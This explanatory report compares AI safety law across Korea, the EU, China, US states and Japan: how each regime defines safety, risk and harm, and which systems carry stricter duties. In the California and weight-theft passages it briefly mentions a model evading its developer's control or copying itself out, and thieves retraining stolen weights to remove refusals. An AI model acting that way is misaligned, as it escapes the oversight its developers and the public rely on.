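# Safety obligations for generative AI providers and how AI law defines safety

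## The laws that require AI to be safe

AI safety law consists of the statutes, regulations and official guidance that oblige companies to control the dangers of the AI they build or sell. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. The dangers include a chatbot giving harmful instructions, a hiring program unfairly rejecting good applicants, and a very capable model helping someone build a weapon. South Korea, the European Union, China and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed binding rules, while Japan relies mainly on guidance without penalties. A company that sells the same product in all of these places can have different duties in each.

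### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Generative AI produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. It relies on a model, a very large network of numbers that a developer has adjusted by training it on huge amounts of data. A system is the finished application built around one or more models, including its chat window, standing instructions, filters and connections to other software. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model inside it can also run a bank's customer service. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and notes that companies frequently adapt them to specialised applications.

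The distinction between models and systems matters because legislators have to attach duties to one or the other. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the reason for regulating models: training determines a model's dangerous capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. The reason for regulating systems is that harm often depends on use. The same model that does little damage drafting restaurant menus can deprive people of their livelihoods when it ranks job applicants.

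The EU regulates both models and systems. Its AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models, which it defines partly as models that "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications", and another for systems in sensitive uses. California's law covers models. Korea applies even its rules for the most powerful AI to systems, as Park (2026) points out in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Park also reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Korean government in 2025 to apply its duties for sensitive uses to systems, not models.

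Several companies usually stand between the developers of an AI system and the people it affects. In Park's recruitment example, company A develops hiring software, perhaps on top of someone else's model, company B resells it, company C uses it to choose staff, and a person, D, applies to C for a job. EU law calls A the provider, B the distributor, C the deployer and D an affected person. Korea's AI Basic Act instead has a single regulated category, the AI business operator, which covers both those who develop and provide AI and those who offer products or services that use it. These two subtypes do not match the EU's "provider" and "deployer", as the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns, so a company cannot assume that its EU category carries over to Korea.

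### The regimes and their dates

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Park calls it the first fully implemented "horizontal" AI law, meaning one that applies the same rules across many industries and uses. The Korean press tends to call it the world's second, as in Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Both descriptions are fair because the EU legislated earlier but has phased in its rules. Amendments on public procurement and on support for people at a disadvantage with AI took effect on 21 July 2026.

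South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding, but the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers it, is deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the national AI strategy council decided on 6 November 2026 to revise the Act and other existing laws before drafting new ones.

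The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties start later. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the timetable with effect from 27 July 2026. Its largest change postponed the duties for high-risk AI, by sixteen months for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment.

| Date | What applies in the EU from then |
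|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; duty to support staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems new to the market |
| 2 December 2026 | The same marking duty for generative systems already on sale before August; new bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
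| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I |

If a high-risk system is on the market before the new duties take effect for systems of its kind, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A company planning a product today already faces the EU's rules on general-purpose models and on marking content, but the better-known high-risk rules will not apply for at least a year.

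China regulates particular AI technologies. It has no general AI statute, and Park thinks one is unlikely. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They are binding, despite the word "interim". They apply alongside separate rules on recommendation algorithms (in effect since March 2022), deepfakes and other synthetic media (January 2023), and the labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025).

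*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. States therefore supply many of the binding rules. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. It succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed.

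New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

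Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and Prabhakar and colleagues find no penalties in it for private companies. The government set out its practical expectations of AI business operators in the AI Guidelines for Business, which it issued in April 2024. These guidelines are not binding, so a company can ignore them without a fine, though a customer may still write them into a contract.

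### Which documents bind

In all of these statutes, legislators state the duty in general terms and leave officials or standards bodies to supply the detail, so someone who reads only the statute will often not know how to comply.

Korea sets out its rules in four layers of increasing detail: the Act, a presidential decree (the Enforcement Decree), ministerial notices and guidelines. Article 32 of the Act, for example, obliges an AI business operator to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the life of any AI system trained with a large enough amount of computation. The decree, rather than the Act, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it adds two further conditions. The minister must then issue a notice on how to carry out the duty and how to submit the results. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary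 of the drafts that the ministry released in September 2025, describes guidelines with several methods for measuring training computation, from theoretical estimates to hardware logs, along with forms and worked examples.

The Act and the decree are legally binding, unlike the guidelines. The force of a notice depends on the clause of the Act that authorises it. Under Article 32, the minister "shall determine and publicly notify" the methods for the largest systems, and nothing in that wording makes the methods optional. Article 34 covers high-impact AI, which means AI in listed fields such as hiring, lending and medical devices. Under that article, the minister must publish details of the required measures but may only recommend that operators follow them.

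The enforcement powers fit this reading. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI, lists the provisions whose suspected breach allows the minister to investigate. The list includes the paragraph of Article 34 that creates the duty but not the paragraph about recommended details. An operator therefore does not break the law merely by departing from the notice on high-impact AI. It must still show that it met the duty some other way, and following the notice will usually be easier.

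The guidelines matter even though they lack legal force. The clearest example is Park's account of how the ministry used one to settle who counts as an AI business operator. The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI treats a company that uses hiring software on its own applicants as only a user, someone the Act protects, although many readers of the Act had assumed such a company was covered. Park objects that the ministry changed the underlying logic of the law by rulemaking when it should have gone back to the legislature. In practice, the guideline now determines whether thousands of employers owe anything under the Act, at least until a court reads the statute differently.

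An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national statute. The Commission can add binding detail through delegated and implementing acts where the regulation allows it. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts that specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that some AI Act duties can be lifted. Most of the practical instructions, however, are in documents that companies don't have to follow.

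Harmonised standards matter most for high-risk systems. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to use them, but a company that does is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an official who disagrees has to overcome that presumption. A company that does not use them must prove that it meets each requirement. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that the Act's operation depends on these standards being completed, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to request more of them "without undue delay", including standards that would satisfy both the AI Act and product-safety laws.

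A code of practice serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Code of 10 July 2025 as the voluntary route to compliance. A provider that refuses to sign it must still meet every duty in the Act. Some codes can also be followed by binding rules. For example, if the Commission judges a code on marking AI-generated content inadequate, it may adopt an implementing act with common rules that would bind everyone.

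Commission guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. Courts can reject that interpretation, but member states must take the guidelines into account when they enforce their penalty rules, so a cautious company has enough reason to follow them.

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. They found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Definitions of general-purpose AI appeared mainly in guidance and strategy papers, where a precise definition has the least effect. Outside the EU, they found no jurisdiction in the group that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

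### Results, procedures and disclosures

A law meant to make AI safer can require companies to achieve a result, follow a procedure or disclose information. The choice determines what companies must produce and what officials can check.

A result rule specifies the outcome and lets the company choose the method. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the EU has banned the sale of AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An official can, in principle, test compliance by trying the product. Testing is harder for a general image generator, which has innocent purposes but can still produce such images. The ban also covers general generators if this output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. To apply that standard, the official must judge the company's precautions as well as the images,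 which makes the rule somewhat procedural.

A procedure rule tells a company what work it must do. In Korea, for example, an operator of high-impact AI must draw up and operate a risk management plan. Such rules suit dangers that nobody can yet measure, and officials can check them easily by asking to see the plan. But a duty to manage risk does not fix how much risk may remain, so a company can have excellent plans for a product that keeps hurting people. Park also finds the Korean ministry's list of procedures too generic. Hiring tools and railway control systems fail in very different ways, yet the list's broad steps take little account of what the AI is for.

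A disclosure rule requires a company to share information. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer in California to publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits the dangers of its most capable models. It is easy to check whether the developer has published the framework. But the developer largely chooses its own level of safety, and the rule works only if customers, journalists, investors or officials read the framework and react.

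Most regimes combine outright bans, required procedures and disclosures, in different proportions. The EU uses all three. Korea's Act has no list of prohibited practices, and its main duties are to assess and manage risk, keep records, notify users and label output. An official who applies it will mostly check what a company did and announced, and much less often whether the AI itself turned out to be harmless.

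## What AI laws mean by safety

Most AI safety statutes do not define safety. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines 68 terms, but "safety" and "harm" are not among them. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" without defining safety. Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act is titled "Obligation to Ensure AI Safety", but the Act does not explain the word either. Legislators mostly defined risk instead. To determine whether its product is legally safe, a company therefore has to work out which harms count under the statute, who has to suffer them, and how severe they must be.

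### Safety as tolerable risk

The idea behind most of these definitions comes from engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers call Guide 51, is advice from two international standards organisations to the committees that write safety standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". It defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society".

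A safe product can therefore hurt people. A ladder is safe in this sense if falls from it are rare or mild enough for society to accept. The guide advises committees to avoid the word "safe" where it adds nothing, because the public tends to take it as a promise of no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example. The definition has barely changed since the guide's first edition, ISO/IEC (1990), which defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

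Guide 51 leaves the tolerable level of risk open but offers several ways to find it, including social values, cost effectiveness and a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. It also calls for a review when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. This approach is hard to apply to AI because nobody has settled how often a chatbot may give bad medical advice, and the achievable error rate can change within months.

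EU product law makes the same idea a binding duty. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, requires companies to supply consumers only with safe products. In normal or reasonably foreseeable use, a safe product presents no risk or only "the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", and those risks must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. Every other product is a "dangerous product".

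The regulation lists what an assessor must consider, including the product's design, its warnings, the other products it connects to, and its effect on children and other vulnerable people. Where relevant, the assessor must also consider the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", so the assessment covers products whose behaviour changes after sale. A product is not considered dangerous just because a safer one is on the market. The regulation's definition is stricter than Guide 51's because it allows only minimum risks, but narrower because it covers only the health and safety of consumers, not damage to property or the environment.

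### The wording in each regime

**European Union.** The AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51 because the Act's core follows Europe's product-safety regime, as Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025). However, the Act lists many more protected interests than Guide 51. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, the Act aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Recital 5, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that harm may be physical, psychological, societal or economic.

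Safety is one of three protected interests in the EU, and where the Act uses the word alone, it has roughly its old engineering meaning. The clearest case is the "safety component", a part of a product or AI system that can trigger stricter duties. The Digital Omnibus tightened this definition in 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would not qualify on that ground, but software that detects a person caught in the lift's doors would. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. Three related provisions on classification apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The legislators narrowed the meaning of "safety" here but not the Act's aims,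 since the Omnibus's preamble repeatedly reaffirms the protection of fundamental rights.

The Act also defines "systemic risk" for general-purpose models. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the model. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. Because "high-impact" is relative to the most advanced models, a model's capabilities can stop qualifying once rivals overtake it, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

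**South Korea.** Korean law defines an AI system as high-impact if it operates in a listed field and could significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Park traces the term "high-impact AI" to a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025.

English translations of the Korean act differ on how probable the effect must be. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, uses "may have a significant impact" in its *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), while the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee uses "is likely to have". A foreign company unsure whether its system is covered could reach opposite answers from the two translations, so it should have a lawyer check the Korean text. The list of fields is also open-ended. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research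 centre, ends the list with a power to add other fields by presidential decree.

Korea came closest to defining safety in 2026, when the science ministry drafted its notice on Article 32, which covers the largest systems. The Business Software Alliance's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of risk, which combines the chance of an infringement of someone's "life, body, or fundamental rights" with how serious the damage could be. This is Guide 51's formula, except that the list of harms omits damage to property and the environment and adds infringement of rights.

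However, the draft still covers property indirectly, through its reference to fundamental rights. The Alliance points out that these rights, set out in Articles 10 to 37 of Korea's Constitution, include property, equality, privacy, freedom of occupation and protection of honour. Under a literal reading of the draft, a chatbot's tendency to defame people would be a safety risk.

**California and New York.** SB 53 has by far the most precise account of harm. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

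- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, which can be intangible

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
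- evades the control of its developer or user

The legislature excluded information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

These numbers set how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. "Foreseeable and material" has no set percentage, so two developers could agree that a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophic risk. The numbers may also stay the same for a long time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but the statute does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

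New York now uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state's earlier figure was 100 deaths, according to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), which was written before the amendment.

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety, which in English usually concerns accidents, and security, which usually concerns attackers, so translators have to choose between them. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* and a set of *Basic Security Requirements* for generative AI, and both Chinese titles use *anquan*.

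*Anquan*, the Chinese word for "safety", also covers national security, so political content falls within it. Article 4 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI prohibits content that incites subversion of the state. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination and not to endanger other people's physical or mental health. A foreign company that reads *anquan* as "safety" in the Western sense will miss a large part of what Chinese officials check.

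**Japan.** The AI Guidelines for Business list safety as one of ten principles. AI businesses should not harm the lives, bodies or property of stakeholders, or harm people's minds or the environment. Fairness, privacy and security are separate principles.

Japan's AI Safety Institute uses "AI safety" much more broadly. Its guide to evaluating AI includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency in the term. Its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) begins with the government's 2019 human-centred AI principles and then covers UNESCO's work on AI ethics. A supplier whose Japanese customer asks for "AI safety" should ask which sense the customer means.

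### Where the definitions part

The regimes differ most in the interests they protect. All of them cover human life. Guide 51, California and Japan also cover property, and Korea covers it as a constitutional right. Only the EU and Korea include fundamental rights in their central definitions, and only China requires AI providers to keep the political order safe.

They also protect different people. The EU's product regulation protects consumers. The AI Act, SB 53 and Japan's guidelines are not limited to consumers, so they also cover bystanders who have never used the product. Korea's draft notice refers to any "person", but the ministry's rulemaking, as Park describes it, favours users such as employers over affected persons such as job applicants. The definition of risk can therefore include people who get little protection from the duties as the ministry interprets them.

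Guide 51, the AI Act's general definition and the Korean draft set no minimum amount of harm. Because risk combines probability and severity, a small but frequent injury can matter as much as a rare disaster. California's definition sets a minimum, and an incident that kills exactly 50 people, injures nobody else and damages little property falls below it.

None of these definitions sets an acceptable level of risk. Under the AI Act, the risk that remains in a high-risk system must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement first. Harmonised standards, which are written by private organisations, may guide it. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" around softer technical standards, and worry about both the substance and the legitimacy of that design. Their worry is reasonable, because engineers can measure how often a system fails but have no special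 authority to decide how many failures the public should accept.

California leaves even more to the company. Under SB 53, a large developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the law does not set a level of remaining risk at which it must stop. In Korea, the operator assesses its risks by methods the minister prescribes. In China, the state decides far more itself, including numerical pass marks for generated content. Japanese companies decide for themselves, subject to pressure from customers and the government.

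### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases show how much a law's wording matters. In the first, a general-purpose chatbot tells a man to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, and he dies. In the second, thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and nobody is hurt. In the third, a hiring tool gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.

| Definition | Fatal dosage advice | Stolen weights, no injury | Biased hiring tool |
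|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Harm; unsafe if the risk was not tolerable | Higher risk, no harm yet | Outside |
| EU product regulation | Covered, if the chatbot counts as a product | Mostly outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act: risk | Covered | Higher risk, no harm yet | Covered as a matter of rights |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Doubtful | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| Korea's draft notice | Covered | Higher risk, no harm yet | Covered as a matter of rights |
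| California and New York | Outside | Covered only if a catastrophe becomes foreseeable | Outside |
| China | Covered | Covered as security | Partly covered |
| Japan's safety principle | Covered | Outside; security principle | Outside; fairness principle |

In the table, "covered" means only that the harm fits the definition. Whether the company owes a duty also depends on the kind of system and the company's role.

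California's definition doesn't cover the dosage case, even when many people die. Suppose the chatbot gives a fatal answer to one user in ten million. It would kill ten people if it had 100 million users and a hundred if it had a billion. A hundred deaths is well above California's threshold, but the definition requires a single incident, and these deaths would come from separate conversations. The harm must also involve a weapon, a crime committed without supervision, or an escape from control, and bad medical advice is none of these.

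The EU's definition of systemic risk fits this case almost as badly. The harm is widespread enough to qualify, but weaker chatbots also give wrong doses, so the danger is hardly specific to the most advanced models. Guide 51 fits best because it requires the assessor to consider how often the fatal answer occurs and whether the developer could easily prevent it.

The theft of a model's weights can be a safety problem before anyone gets hurt. In Guide 51's terms, such a theft is a "hazardous event", meaning an event that can cause harm. Thieves can retrain the model to remove its refusals and then use it for exactly what the developer tried to prevent. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, so a provider with poor security can break the law before any theft.

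California's law treats the theft of model weights as a safety matter only in part. Its definition of catastrophic risk extends to a developer's "storage" of a model, and a large developer must publish how it secures unreleased weights. But a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Losing weights worth several billion dollars to a human thief doesn't change this, because the property loss has to come from something the model did. The loss might count if the model evaded its developer's control and copied itself out.

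An earlier, broader version of New York's law listed theft of model weights among its safety incidents, as the National Law Review reported. Miller and colleagues summarise that rule as covering thefts that increased the risk of mass harm. Under the amended law, theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The change is a loss for officials, who would want to hear about such a theft in time to prevent the injury.

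The regimes differ most clearly on the hiring tool. A rejected applicant has suffered no injury to health or damage to property, so the tool can be safe by Guide 51's definition and still unfairly treat every woman who applies. In the EU and Korea, it infringes the right to equality. China's Interim Measures require providers to prevent sex discrimination, but they apply to generative services offered to the public, so they usually wouldn't cover a ranking tool that a company uses internally. In California, the employer must still obey employment-discrimination law, but SB 53 doesn't cover the tool and so doesn't require anyone to look for the bias beforehand.

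### Broad or narrow

The argument over how much "safety" should include has been especially heated in Korea. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reported that when the ministry announced its draft decree in late 2025, civil-society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and industry replied that it would "hinder AI competitiveness". The National Human Rights Commission of Korea then criticised the draft. In *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, a group of civil-society organisations backed the Commission and called for a law that protects the people AI affects.

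The best argument for a broad definition of safety is that unfair treatment by software is hard for the people affected to detect. A woman rejected by a hiring tool rarely learns why, and she cannot see that it did the same to thousands of others. Yet discrimination law usually depends on someone like her to complain. The developer can run thousands of test applications before release and directly measure differences in how the tool treats different groups. Safety law has always aimed to find defects before a product goes on sale, and it would be odd to require testing for a toaster but not for software that decides who gets a job. A broad definition does not guarantee her a remedy, however. Kaminski and Selbst note that the AI Act gives individuals no right of redress, even though it aims to protect their rights.

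Supporters of a narrow definition reply that other laws already deal with such harms. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on matters such as bias and discrimination. Park makes a related argument that a single AI law for all fields tends to duplicate existing rules, because the harms AI causes differ from field to field and are hard to separate from those already regulated in each. On the narrow view, a safety statute should concentrate on disasters, because lawsuits cannot put those harms right. No court can compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and few companies could pay a judgment of that size.

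The Korean draft uses its definition of risk to decide which incidents companies must report. The Business Software Alliance finds it unclear whether an infringement of a person's "body" requires physical injury, or how serious a breach of constitutional rights must be to count. It predicts that companies will report trivial errors, making the important cases harder to find. It also warns that companies may assess fewer risks so that they have fewer to report. It wants the ministry to name specific harms, such as death, serious physical injury or major property damage.

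The Alliance's warning about incentives is persuasive, but most of its complaint is about vagueness, and a broad definition does not have to be vague. The Alliance cites the EU's definition of a serious incident as "highly specific", and that definition includes breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer can apply it by asking whether, for example, an employer broke equal-treatment law. Korea could make its wording much easier to apply by referring to particular statutes instead of constitutional rights in general. Narrow definitions can also be vague, as with California's phrase "foreseeable and material".

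Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using the same definition of safety for both risk assessment and urgent reporting. Testing for unfairness as well as physical danger places a moderate burden on developers, and they can do it on their own schedule. The burden would be much larger if they had to report every infringement of a right within 24 hours, as the Korean draft would require. The ministry could keep rights in the definition used for risk assessment and require urgent reports only for deaths, serious injuries and other severe harms that it lists. That would meet most of the Alliance's objection, and developers would still have to check whether their systems treat people unfairly.

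## Deciding which systems carry stricter duties

Legislators use two tests to decide which AI needs the strictest rules. The first is what a system is used for, because a mistake in hiring staff or running a reactor does more harm than a mistake in writing an invitation. The second is how much computation, or "compute", was used to train the model, because nobody can list in advance everything a very capable model might do. Korea and the EU apply both tests, and a single product can meet both. The frontier AI laws of California and New York apply only the compute test.

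### Korea's ten fields

The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI splits the statutory definition into two steps. The operator first checks whether its system works in a listed field, then judges whether the system's impact could be significant. The second step excludes many uses. The table lists the ten fields, following CSET's translation of the Act, alongside the uses that remain, according to Park's summary of the guideline.

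| Field in the Act | What the guideline covers |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Drinking water production | Fully automated water supply |
| Health care services | Care in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
| Medical devices | Devices in the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain nuclear facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations or arrests | Certain uses |
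| Judgements about individuals, such as hiring and loans | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Highly automated cars, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, certain traffic systems |
| Decisions by public bodies | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking and costs |
| Student assessment before university | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |

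The field depends on what the AI does, not the company's industry. The lawyer 이근우 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* gives the example of a car-parts maker whose software for screening job applicants belongs to the employment field.

The guideline sets separate criteria for each sector to decide whether an impact is "significant", according to Andrew Eichen's guide to the Act for the privacy association IAPP. For decisions about individuals, the criteria include whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm. For medical devices, the operator looks up the device's class under an existing law. Under the 2025 draft, operators were also supposed to consider a system's positive effects and social acceptability, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025).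 Those two factors give a company a lot of room to argue in its own favour.

### When a person makes the final decision

In many fields, whether a system carries stricter duties depends on human review. Eichen reports that a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. The rationale is that the reviewer can catch a bad score before anyone loses a job or a loan because of it. If the reviewer merely signs off on the output, the software has in effect made the decision, and the system is more likely to be high-impact.

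이근우 contrasts a tool that corrects typing errors in CVs with one that scores and ranks applicants. The first only assists a person's judgement, while the second effectively determines who is rejected. This holds even when an employee is named as the approver, if that employee just copies the ranking. A screen that has only an "approve" button may even count against the company, as evidence that the review was a formality.

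If a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and a manager carefully reviews only the top 20, the software alone has rejected the other 980. An official should ask who looked at those rejections. It also helps to know how long reviewers spend on each case, what they see besides the score, and how often they overrule it. A reviewer who has agreed with the software in all 2,000 cases might have been right every time, but the company will struggle to show that the review had any effect.

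This exclusion is somewhat circular. The Act requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but under the guideline, human oversight is a reason not to classify a system as high-impact. A company with diligent reviewers can therefore avoid the duties to plan for risks and keep records. If the reviewers later come to trust the software and stop checking, the system may become high-impact even though its code has not changed.

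The exclusion also explains why the class is nearly empty, since most hiring, lending and medical software still passes its results to an employee or a doctor. Park reports that in January 2026 the ministry said few current uses qualify other than self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, and described the rules as aimed at future risks. A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions without needing a person ready to take over. Even these cars can be exempt from some of the duties if they meet the requirements of their own sector's law.

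The ministry's remark seems to go further than its guideline. As the table shows, the guideline covers hiring only when it is fully automated, but it covers some loan reviews that AI merely "significantly" affects, so a lender that relied on the remark alone would be taking a risk. Park's summary also mentions no automation requirement for school exams.

### Who makes the classification

Article 33 of the Act requires the operator to classify its own system before offering the product. 이근우 advises companies to keep a written record even when they conclude that the stricter duties don't apply, setting out which AI they compared with which field and why they thought the impact insignificant. Without that record, a company cannot prove that it carried out the review.

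An operator unsure of its system's status can ask the ministry to confirm it, and must include a description of the product and an outline of its training data. The reply can take a long time, so 이근우 suggests allowing for it in the launch schedule. Eichen adds that the ministry's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court.

Many companies are unsure whether their systems count as high-impact. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions by late September 2026, and 117 of them concerned high-impact status, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. A law professor at Hanyang University told 조 that people can reasonably disagree about what "significant impact" means, and that the criteria should be in binding law so that companies can predict how their systems will be classified.

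The ministry released the guideline on 22 January 2026 and revised it a week later, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* records. It is now revising the guideline again and aims to finish in January 2027, or in the first half of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). A company that classifies a product this winter will probably have to classify it again under the revised guideline.

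### The EU's two routes to high-risk status

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on either the product it belongs to or its use. The first route covers AI that is a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, such as a lift or a toy, or is itself such a product. This route applies only if the product's safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second route covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

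A system on the Annex III list escapes if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act ties this exception to four kinds of minor task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a report
- spotting departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh grade, without replacing the teacher's judgement
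- preparing material for an assessment, such as translating a file before a caseworker reads it

A provider that relies on the exception must document why its system qualifies. The exception never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's performance at work.

The two regimes can therefore classify the same product differently. For example, a manager might use a tool that scores job applicants but still read every application and make her own decision. In Korea, her review would probably take the tool out of the high-impact class. In the EU, the tool stays high-risk however careful she is, because scoring applicants is profiling. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with that classification. Eichen warns companies not to assume that a high-risk system in Europe will get the same treatment in Korea, or the reverse.

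The EU's approach is easier to apply to software with many customers. If a developer sells its scoring tool to 500 employers, some will review the results properly and others will not, and the developer cannot easily find out which. Under the Korean guideline, the same tool could therefore be high-impact at one employer but not at another. The EU's approach avoids this problem, but it also imposes full duties on some tools that people already supervise well.

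### How to estimate training compute

The compute test is based on the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training, measured in FLOP. Eichen gives the Korean threshold in operations "per second", which is a unit of speed rather than a total.

Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of words that it learns from. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

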